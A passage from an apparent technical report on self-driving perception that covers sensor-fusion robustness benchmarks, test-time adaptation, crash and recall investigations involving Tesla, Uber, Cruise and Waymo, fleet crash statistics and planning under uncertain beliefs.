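| Lidar only | 64.7 |
| Both | 68.5 |
| Both, cameras soiled | 65.7 |
| Both, 90% of laser points removed | 50.1 |

In both damaged cases, the combined detector still beats the undamaged sensor alone. That is the most one could hope for from redundancy, but it depends on the kind of damage. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) removed whole laser beams rather than random points, leaving eight of 32 beams (or four, according to their table of settings). BEVFusion's score fell from 69.2 to 12.1 even with clean camera images, about a third of what Kumar and colleagues measured with cameras alone. The network may perform so much worse because removing beams changes the pattern of points, whereas random removal only thins out the points on each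 object.

Corrupted sensor data can also hurt a detector more than missing data. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested MoME, a detector designed to withstand sensor failures by using separate decoders for cameras, lidar and both together. It scores 71.2 on clean data and 42.4 with no lidar data, but only 10.8 with simulated crosstalk, in which pulses from other lidars add false points. Published results for BEVFusion under crosstalk are around 67, so this weakness is specific to MoME rather than common to all fusion detectors.

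Simulations of lidar beam loss differ a great deal. MoME scores 54.8 with a four-beam lidar in Thai and colleagues' test, but 23.1 in Dong, Thakkar and colleagues' beam test. A score from one simulation is therefore a poor guide to how a model would perform with a real fault.

### Three repairs from 2026

MoME chooses among its three decoders for each object, but carmakers would have to train it as a new detector. Thai and colleagues instead leave an existing detector unchanged and insert small correction networks just before the sensors' features are merged. For the camera features C, the correction is

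C′ = C + γ · R(C)

where R is the correction network and γ starts at zero, so the repaired detector initially gives exactly the same output as the original. Training on artificially damaged data then adjusts only γ and R. The lidar correction works similarly, but chooses among several alternative versions of the features at each location.

On KITTI, this raised one detector's average score over 20 corruptions from 73.7 to 77.0. Its score in simulated snow rose from 34.6 to 54.7, and its score on clean data barely changed. MoME improved much less on nuScenes. Its average rose from 62.2 to 63.2, and its clean score fell by 0.5. Under crosstalk, the repaired MoME reached 16.3, still far below its score with the lidar switched off.

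Dong, Thakkar and colleagues correct the features after they have been merged. Their Post Fusion Stabilizer first rescales the features, using an average over the whole scene. It then estimates how reliable each cell of the grid is. During training, the target for this estimate is the share of a cell's laser points that survived the simulated damage. A final network fills in features where reliability is low. The stabilizer raised BEVFusion's score from 58.8 to 63.2 in simulated darkness, but only from 12.1 to 17.5 after the loss of laser beams, where a camera-only detector would still do better.

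They also tested it on 200 frames from their own car, which had one camera and one lidar. BEVFusion's score rose from 24.1 to 29.2 at night and from 32.9 to 35.3 by day. These gains are encouraging because they didn't train on data from that car, but 200 frames is a small sample.

The third repair estimates damage before the features are merged, and Tao, Jin and colleagues built it into a driving policy instead of a detector. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026), a program damages the training images and scans and records how badly it damaged each pixel, as a number M between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict a variance V for each pixel, with the target

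log V = log V_clean + αM

For the camera, α is 3, so a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times its normal variance. The policy multiplies each region's features by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number. This suppresses a mud-covered patch and keeps the rest of the image. A second weight adjusts how much the policy relies on the camera as a whole relative to the lidar.

The table shows driving scores in the CARLA simulator. Each score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, up to a maximum of 100. TransFuser is an older policy that also merges camera and lidar data.

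| Policy | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for both sensors | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The test used the same 13 types of fault as training, although some were more severe. A shift in colour hardly changed the predicted variance, so the network can fail to detect even a type of damage it trained on. Tao and colleagues also give no driving scores for undamaged sensors, so it is unclear whether the method worsens driving when the sensors work normally.

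All three methods learn from simulated damage. They widen the range of conditions a system can handle, but they may still miss a fault that nobody simulated, and the reliability estimate may be wrong at the same time as the detector.

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla draws the opposite conclusion from such failures and leaves the extra sensors out. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them and the cameras when they disagree. Tesla also argues that people drive by sight on roads designed for sight, so cameras already provide the necessary information and a network only has to be trained on enough driving to extract it.

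The results above somewhat support the first argument. In Tao and colleagues' simulation, a policy with only a damaged camera scored 18.4, while one that gave equal weight to the same camera and a working lidar scored 14.7. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs, but the working lidar clearly didn't make up for the damaged camera.

Makers who use several sensors reply that disagreement between them is useful. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from Mobileye, argues that the sensors fail in different ways even in the same weather. Fog can make a camera miss an object, but it is more likely to make a lidar report one that isn't there. Metal objects that mislead a radar don't affect a camera. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that the sensors can't be checked against each other if they all feed a single channel, and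 proposes separate channels that can each drive the car safely. By that standard, Waymo's three kinds of sensor give less protection than their number suggests, because they feed a shared encoder.

Musk's question has an answer if the software has an accurate estimate of each sensor's current reliability. Suppose a radar with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 reports a pedestrian, and the camera reports nobody. In fog, where the camera's hit rate is 0.40, the estimated probability that someone is there should rise from 0.01 to 0.22. If the software still uses the camera's clear-weather hit rate of 0.95, the estimate rises only to 0.02, so the radar report has little effect. A second sensor therefore helps much more if the car can detect fog.

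Existing benchmarks can't settle the dispute over lidar. The gap between 35.6 and 64.7 in Kumar and colleagues' table favours lidar, but nuScenes contains only 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, and Tesla's claim is about what cameras can do with far more data. Crash statistics, including the cases in the federal investigation of Tesla, can't settle it either, because they compare cars that differ in much more than their sensors.

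A better test would use cars that carry all three sensors. Engineers would train one system on the cameras alone and another on all the sensors, with the same recordings and computing power, and run both on the same drives through fog, glare and darkness. They would count the pedestrians each system missed within stopping distance and how often each would have braked for nothing. People would need to check the disputed cases, since using lidar as the ground truth would hide lidar's own mistakes. Repeating the comparison with ten times as much training data would show whether more data narrows the gap. Tesla would be right that the extra sensors aren't needed if the camera system missed no more people than the full system, even in poor visibility, but wrong if the full system kept finding people whom the cameras missed, without many more false alarms.

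### Adapting to new conditions while driving

A network can also adapt to conditions without new hardware. *Test-time adaptation* changes a trained model during use, based on the unlabelled data it receives. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Tent, in 2021.

Tent works on the normalisation layers that many networks contain. Such a layer rescales each feature x:

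y = γ · (x − μ) / s + β

Here μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. In ordinary use, all four stay fixed after training. Tent changes them as follows:

1. It collects a batch of incoming images and recalculates μ and s from that batch.
2. It runs the network and computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is high when the network is undecided.
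3. It calculates how small changes to γ and β would affect the average entropy, and moves them in the direction that lowers it.
4. It repeats this with the next batch, and leaves all the other weights alone.

The first step alone can correct a simple shift. Suppose a feature that responds to pedestrians has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, and a pedestrian produces a value of 14, which the layer normalises to 1. Fog lowers the mean to 6, the standard deviation to 2 and the pedestrian's value to 8. Normalising with the clear-weather statistics now gives −0.5, which wrongly indicates less evidence of a pedestrian than average, while normalising with the fog statistics gives 1 again.

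The third step relies on the network's top prediction usually being right. If it is, making predictions more confident moves the decision boundary away from the crowded parts of the data; otherwise, it reinforces the error. A classifier labelled the mattress on the road "vehicle" with a probability of 0.60, and Tent would push that probability towards 1. If a real pedestrian got a probability of 0.4 in fog, Tent would push that probability towards 0. Each update makes the next mistake of the same kind more likely, and entropy reaches its minimum if the network gives every input the same label with full confidence.

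Long uniform runs of data cause a different problem. If every image in a batch shows a crowd, the feature for pedestrians is high throughout, and subtracting the batch mean removes much of the evidence that anyone is there. After an hour on a motorway, the statistics may suit only motorways. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, found that adaptation can fail when batches are small, mix several shifts or contain unbalanced classes, and that lowering entropy can lead the model to give every input the same label. A car's video has all of these properties at some point. Tao and colleagues had a related problem in training. Batches of clean and damaged images produced statistics that fitted neither, so they froze the statistics.

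Common safeguards are to skip the least certain inputs, limit how far the parameters can move, and return to the original weights from time to time. Newer methods also retain more information from earlier conditions. According to Thai and colleagues, MOS, which Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025) designed for lidar detectors, stores earlier versions of the detector and combines them as conditions change. If fog gives way to sunshine, the detector can draw on a version that suited sunshine.

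The 2026 repairs do not learn during driving. The first part of the Post Fusion Stabilizer resembles Tent in that it chooses a new γ and β for each scene. But a network with fixed weights computes them, so the same input always produces the same output, and unusual driving conditions don't change how the stabilizer handles later scenes. However, it can respond only in ways it learned beforehand. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues plan to add online updates for shifts that the training didn't cover.

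### Testing a module that changes

A module that adapts during use is no longer the one its developers tested. Its measured hit rate, its calibration and its runtime monitor's alarm threshold all come from tests of the original weights. Tent also raises confidence by design, so a high confidence score after adaptation is weaker evidence that the module is right.

Developers could test the adaptation procedure instead of a single network, but the result depends on the order in which conditions occur. If each of ten stretches of a drive can have any of five conditions, there are nearly ten million possible sequences. Two cars that leave the factory with identical software may also produce different estimates at the same junction a week later, which makes a failure hard to reproduce.

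A car can limit some of this risk by resetting its weights at the start of each trip, or by testing every update on stored labelled images before using it. It can also run the original network alongside the adapted one and treat growing disagreement as a warning. None of these checks works well in fog unless the stored images include fog, and in fog the original network may be the one that is wrong. A more cautious option is to send the recordings back for retraining, so that engineers can test the new version before any car uses it. But this gives up the main advantage of adaptation, which is helping the car when it first encounters fog.

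## What do crashes, recalls and fleet statistics show?

Crash investigations and recall filings describe what happened on public roads, whereas benchmarks test perception in conditions that researchers choose. These records are sometimes detailed enough to distinguish three similar-looking faults. The perception module may have missed something, such as a stopped car in fog. The system may have failed to detect that the fog had made its perception unreliable, and so given no warning. Or the car may have detected the danger and driven on anyway. Another sensor or more training data might fix the first fault, and a better runtime monitor might fix the second, but none of these helps much with the third.

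### Missed cars and late warnings at Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, it added a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, spent 17 months examining how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed crashes beyond those that had prompted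 the investigation, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning helps very little. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in a second and needs about 83 metres to stop, assuming the driver takes one second to react and then brakes firmly. A driver alerted one second before reaching a stopped car has barely begun to brake when the cars collide.

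Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, after which the agency usually either closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by the American site Electrek. On July 2, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by August 12. Neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public.

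NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a good guide to what an outsider would need to know about a monitor. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It asks how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the monitor's counts of correct and false alarms, its threshold, and any changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including their effect on missed detections. Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also wants the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which bears on the dispute over sensors.

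Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which leaves the driver responsible for noticing trouble. But Elon Musk has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla has advertised it for whiteouts. A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over in fog before an alert appears. Tesla also said in April 2025 that direct photon counting, which uses the camera's raw signal, eliminates the problem of glare. In its March 2026 findings, the regulator still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars.

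Nine crashes can't show how often Tesla's FSD fails in fog. NHTSA learned of them because something went wrong, nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in fog, and the agency believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

### Wrong estimates at Uber and Cruise

In two older crashes, the car detected a person but got the rest of its state estimate wrong. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' driverless programmes.

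In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

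A single position does not show motion. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in two and a half seconds. A tracker that keeps her earlier positions can predict that she will soon be in front of the car. One that has just discarded them has to predict her path from the object's class alone, and Uber's software assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a bicycle would probably continue along its lane. A Bayes filter that kept the object's class and motion as separate parts of the state would not have this problem, because new evidence about whether she was a cyclist would not erase the evidence that she was moving sideways.

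About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system recognised that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed the planner to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The tracking error, the braking delay and the driver's inattention all contributed, and correcting any of them might have saved the victim or reduced the speed of the impact.

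In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too, then stopped. According to engineers whom Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about six metres. One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

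Pulling over after a collision is normally cautious, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. It was harmful here because the car's estimate of what had just happened was wrong. Ordinary detection benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this weakness because they contain few, if any, images of a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

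### When Waymo's cars detected the problem

Waymo's recalls include clearer cases of a bad response to a hazard that the car had detected. (A recall of driverless cars usually means that the company changes the software or the rules for using the fleet, and nobody takes a car to a garage.)

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping. The system already had enough information to justify stopping, though a better flood detector might have reduced the uncertainty. As with the pedestrian assigned a probability of 0.32, the right action depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

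US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In the school-bus recall, Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long been programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it.

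The car detected the bus, and its rule about moving out of the way had not changed, but the input to that rule had. This is a distribution shift inside the software, which one team can cause by improving a component that another team's component depends on. Testing only the accuracy of the new predictions might not have revealed it.

Between November 5 and 17, 2025, Waymo installed a fix for the fault that led its cars to pass buses. It counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It is not clear whether these cars passed the buses because of the same fault or for other reasons.

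Another recall, from November 2026, concerns how Waymo cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This looks like the old problem of keeping track of a pedestrian hidden behind a van, since an instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. But it's unclear from the public accounts whether the car's software lost the instruction or retained it and gave it too little weight. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

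### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway cases are harder to classify because Waymo names two causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, which were perception failures because the cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, which Waymo attributes to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

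Even if the software had detected every cone, it might not have recognised that the lane was closed. A lane closure is a fact about the state of the world that the software has to infer from a row of cones, a sign some way back and perhaps a parked lorry with flashing lights. An object list records things with a position and a size, so every entry could be correct while the list left out the most important fact, that the lane was closed.

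| 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Six events in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
| May | Seven cars in the Bay Area, between cones | More restrictions and a software update; freeway driving resumed from June 25 |
| October to early November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents | California ban, nationwide pause and another recall |

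Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its use of information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help.

This did not prevent further incidents in the autumn. Rivers (2026) counts eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more soon after, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman cites "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents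 in May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action.

Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The recall filed later that month covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions in the closed lanes. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports the same for the construction site near Burlingame.

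### Driving in fewer conditions

The flood recall and the freeway pause both rely on narrowing the operating domain, the places and conditions in which the cars may drive. After the flood, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to stop sending cars to certain places when a fast road there was likely to be flooded.

The main advantage of restrictions is speed. Waymo applied the flood restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the incident, while the software for construction zones took about four weeks after the events in May and still did not solve the problem. A restriction also doesn't require the car to recognise the hazard. A weather forecast can keep a car away from a flooded road even if its perception module has never learned to recognise deep water or its camera lens is fogged.

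But a restriction works only if somebody knows about the condition and can predict where it will occur. The closures in Phoenix were planned, so Waymo could in principle have mapped them all, but police slow freeway traffic without advance notice. A company that can't predict a hazard precisely has to exclude much more than the hazard itself. Waymo, for example, has stopped all freeway trips because of a problem with closed lanes. A restriction can also come too late for a car that is already driving when the rain starts.

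Tesla, by contrast, promises that FSD works wherever it is available. Unlike Waymo's cars, which have no driver, Teslas running FSD depend on the driver to recognize when conditions are too difficult and take over, so the late warnings matter a great deal.

### The record over 271 million miles

These cases were all selected because they were failures, so judging how common harm is also requires data on the miles driven without incident. Waymo publishes such an analysis, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

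Analysts count Waymo's injury crashes from the reports it must file with the regulator, including any crash with an alleged injury, whoever was at fault. They calculate the rate for human drivers by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported injury crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. They then adjust this rate to give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ between districts, and to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The table shows injury crashes per million miles.

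| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These rates work out to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,023 for human drivers, a reduction of about 82 percent. Chance alone can't explain a difference of that size. The choice of benchmark matters more. San Francisco has 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the expected human crashes, and excluding it would lower the reduction to 73 percent. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes instead would lower it to 74 percent, and making both changes would lower it to 60 percent. The exact figure depends on these assumptions, but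 Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets under all of them.

The best independent check comes from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They dealt with unreported crashes differently, by reading the description of every incident reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they had 736 incidents involving several companies. About 22 percent were possibly serious enough to report to the police. Because these judgements are subjective, at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they discussed the rest.

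Teoh and colleagues could compute a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. They found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, over nearly 50 million miles. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

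The two analyses give different results for San Francisco. The IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent there, the smallest of the three cities that account for most of the miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The IIHS city figures cover an earlier period and include all police-reportable crashes, not only those with injuries. They also compare Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's adjustment raises the benchmark if its cars drive mainly in districts with many crashes. This probably explains part of the gap, but neither analysis tests it.

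The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways, which the IIHS study leaves out, account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be injured. The second objection is fair, but empty cars probably explain only a small part of the lower injury figures. Crashes in which any airbag deployed are also 82 percent less frequent, and airbags in the other vehicle deploy whether or not anyone is riding in the Waymo. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo drives better than an attentive person. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human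 drivers, but only "on a limited scale".

Crash rates are also an indirect measure of perception. Of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40 percent less often. Many of the remaining crashes are therefore probably caused by other people's mistakes, which a better perception module could do little to prevent.

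### How many miles does it take to show that deaths are rare?

Injury crashes happen often enough to give useful statistics, but deaths are too rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, using the US average at the time of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

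If deaths occur independently at a rate F per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = exp(−F · n)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below F, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5 percent chance of doing the same:

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance, and each death would increase that distance.

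| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

Even these distances are enough only if the fleet is much safer than average. If its true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, the expected number of deaths in 5 billion miles is about 43, and the fleet must drive roughly that far before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

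Shorter records provide very little evidence about fatality rates. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to the end of 2024, but a fleet with the same death rate per mile as the average human driver would have a 58 percent chance of driving 50 million miles without a death.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the formula but don't complete the proof, because the formula requires a record without deaths and Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo had about 3 crashes in this combined category, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent, which is strong evidence about severe crashes in general. The average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also the wrong comparison for Waymo, because it includes rural roads and freeways, where risks differ from those on city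 streets.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's miles come from many software releases, and the school-bus fault appeared with one of them. Quartz puts the total at just over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, a single release would need to stay in use for well over a year to drive 275 million miles. Developers therefore have to assume that most of the evidence about old releases still applies to the new one. That assumption is reasonable for a small change but harder to defend when they replace the method for predicting what other road users will do.

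### Why past miles say little about new conditions

A fleet's crash rate is an average over the conditions in which it has driven:

average rate = Σ_c (share of miles in condition c) × (crash rate in condition c)

Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 50 in dense fog, but drives only 0.1 percent of its miles in fog. The average is then 0.72, and the reduction against the human benchmark of 3.77 falls from 82 to 81 percent. Nobody looking at the total would notice. If the fleet expands to a foggier city, where fog makes up 5 percent of its miles, the average rises to 3.1 and most of the advantage is gone. (Human drivers also crash more in fog, so the real comparison would be somewhat kinder to the fleet.)

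If a fleet has never driven in a condition, its record contains no direct information about that condition. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have had no appreciable snowfall, so neither side of its comparison includes such weather. Reweighting the data can't help because there are no miles in that condition to weight, just as importance weighting fails when the training set has no foggy images.

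How much a fleet's record shows about a rare condition depends on how many times its cars have encountered that condition, not on how many miles they have driven. If cars have come to 20 flooded roads and stopped at every one, the probability of failing at the next could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 encounters without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. The incidents listed in Waymo's November recall begin more than three months after its cars had returned to the freeways with new software, so a summer without incidents would not have shown that the fix worked.

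Failures in a fleet also come in clusters, because all the cars run the same software. NHTSA's recall report describes 13 construction-zone events last spring that happened on only three dates, with seven cars entering closed lanes on one of them. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but identical cars are likely to repeat the mistake until someone corrects the problem or stops the fleet. The rare-event formula treats each mile as an independent trial, so it overstates how much evidence a hundred cars provide by passing the same place on the same night, and it understates the chance of many failures at once.

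Crash records miss some dangerous behaviour. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they did not affect Waymo's injury rate, though each put workers at risk. Even a collision there would have had no proper comparison, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets. Regulators acted on the incidents themselves. According to KQED, California's order also covers testing, so Waymo will have to gather much of its evidence for a return from simulations, closed courses and roads in other states.

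## How can an agent act safely on a belief that may be wrong?

A car that doesn't know whether someone is in its lane still has to choose what to do in the next tenth of a second. The right choice depends on the belief and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000, that braking for nobody costs 1, and that correct choices cost nothing. If a pedestrian is in the lane with probability p, driving on has an expected cost of 1,000p and braking has an expected cost of 1 − p. Braking is therefore better when

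p > 1 / 1,001 ≈ 0.001

The usual prior of 0.01 is ten times this threshold, so the car should brake unless its detector provides good evidence that the lane is empty. In clear weather, one frame without a detection is enough, because it lowers the belief to 0.0005. In fog, the same frame should lower the belief only to 0.006, so the car should still brake. But a filter that still uses the clear-weather hit rate computes 0.0005, and the car drives on because that probability is wrong, even though the decision rule and the costs are fine.

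Raising the penalty for a collision barely helps. A penalty of 1,000,000 lowers the threshold to about one in a million. With independent frames and nobody moving, the filter's belief drops below that threshold after four frames without a detection instead of one, a delay of 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second. The correct belief at that point is still 0.0014.

### Acting on the best estimate or on the whole belief

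A controller that uses *certainty equivalence* picks one estimate of the state and acts as if it were true. If a single detection in clear weather puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.32, such a car assumes there is none and drives on. The expected loss from driving on is about 320, compared with 0.68 from braking.

Certainty equivalence works well in some problems. Suppose a car should stay in the middle of its lane, and the cost is the square of its distance from the middle. If the belief about its position has mean m and variance V, then after the car moves sideways by u the expected cost is

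(m + u)² + V

The uncertainty V adds the same amount to the expected cost whatever the car does, so the best move is −m, as if the car's position were known. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) recall in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that, with linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost, the best policy applies a fixed rule to the Kalman filter's estimate. They add that the errors of a learned perception module are not normally distributed, so this policy is no longer optimal. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) studies certainty equivalence with a learned perception map, again for linear dynamics. Braking for pedestrians also has a very lopsided cost, which makes certainty equivalence a poor choice even when the belief is correct.

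The alternative is to plan over the whole belief, which lets the car count the value of looking again. Suppose it can ease off for one frame at a cost of 0.1, then brake if the detector fires and drive on if it doesn't. Starting from the prior of 0.01 in clear weather, the car would hit a pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.05 and brake for nobody with probability 0.99 × 0.02. The expected cost is

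0.1 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.62

compared with 0.99 for braking at once. In fog, with a hit rate of 0.40, the same plan costs 6.12. Waiting for more frames improves it, but even the best number, eight, leaves an expected cost of 1.06. So a planner with the correct rates would have the car take another look in clear weather and brake immediately in fog. A certainty-equivalent controller would never pay for a look, since it acts as if there were nothing left to find out.

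Planning of this kind takes a lot of computation because a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations that might follow. With three actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan covers 31 situations, so there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, possible plans. Practical planners discard most of these early, sample a few likely futures or look only a few steps ahead. All of them still rely on the sensor model they have, so a belief planner that uses the clear-weather rates in fog makes the same mistake as the simple threshold.

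### Guarantees from a limit on the error

Control theorists often set aside the probabilities and look for an action that is safe for every state the estimate could correspond to. This requires a limit on how far the estimate can be from the true state.

Dean and colleagues derive such a limit from the training data. If the error of the perception module changes by at most S for each unit of distance between states, then at a state x near a training state x_d,

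error(x) ≤ error(x_d) + S · distance(x, x_d)

Suppose a network misjudges the car's position in the lane by 0.1 metres at a training position, and S is 0.2. Half a metre from that training position, the error is at most 0.2 metres.

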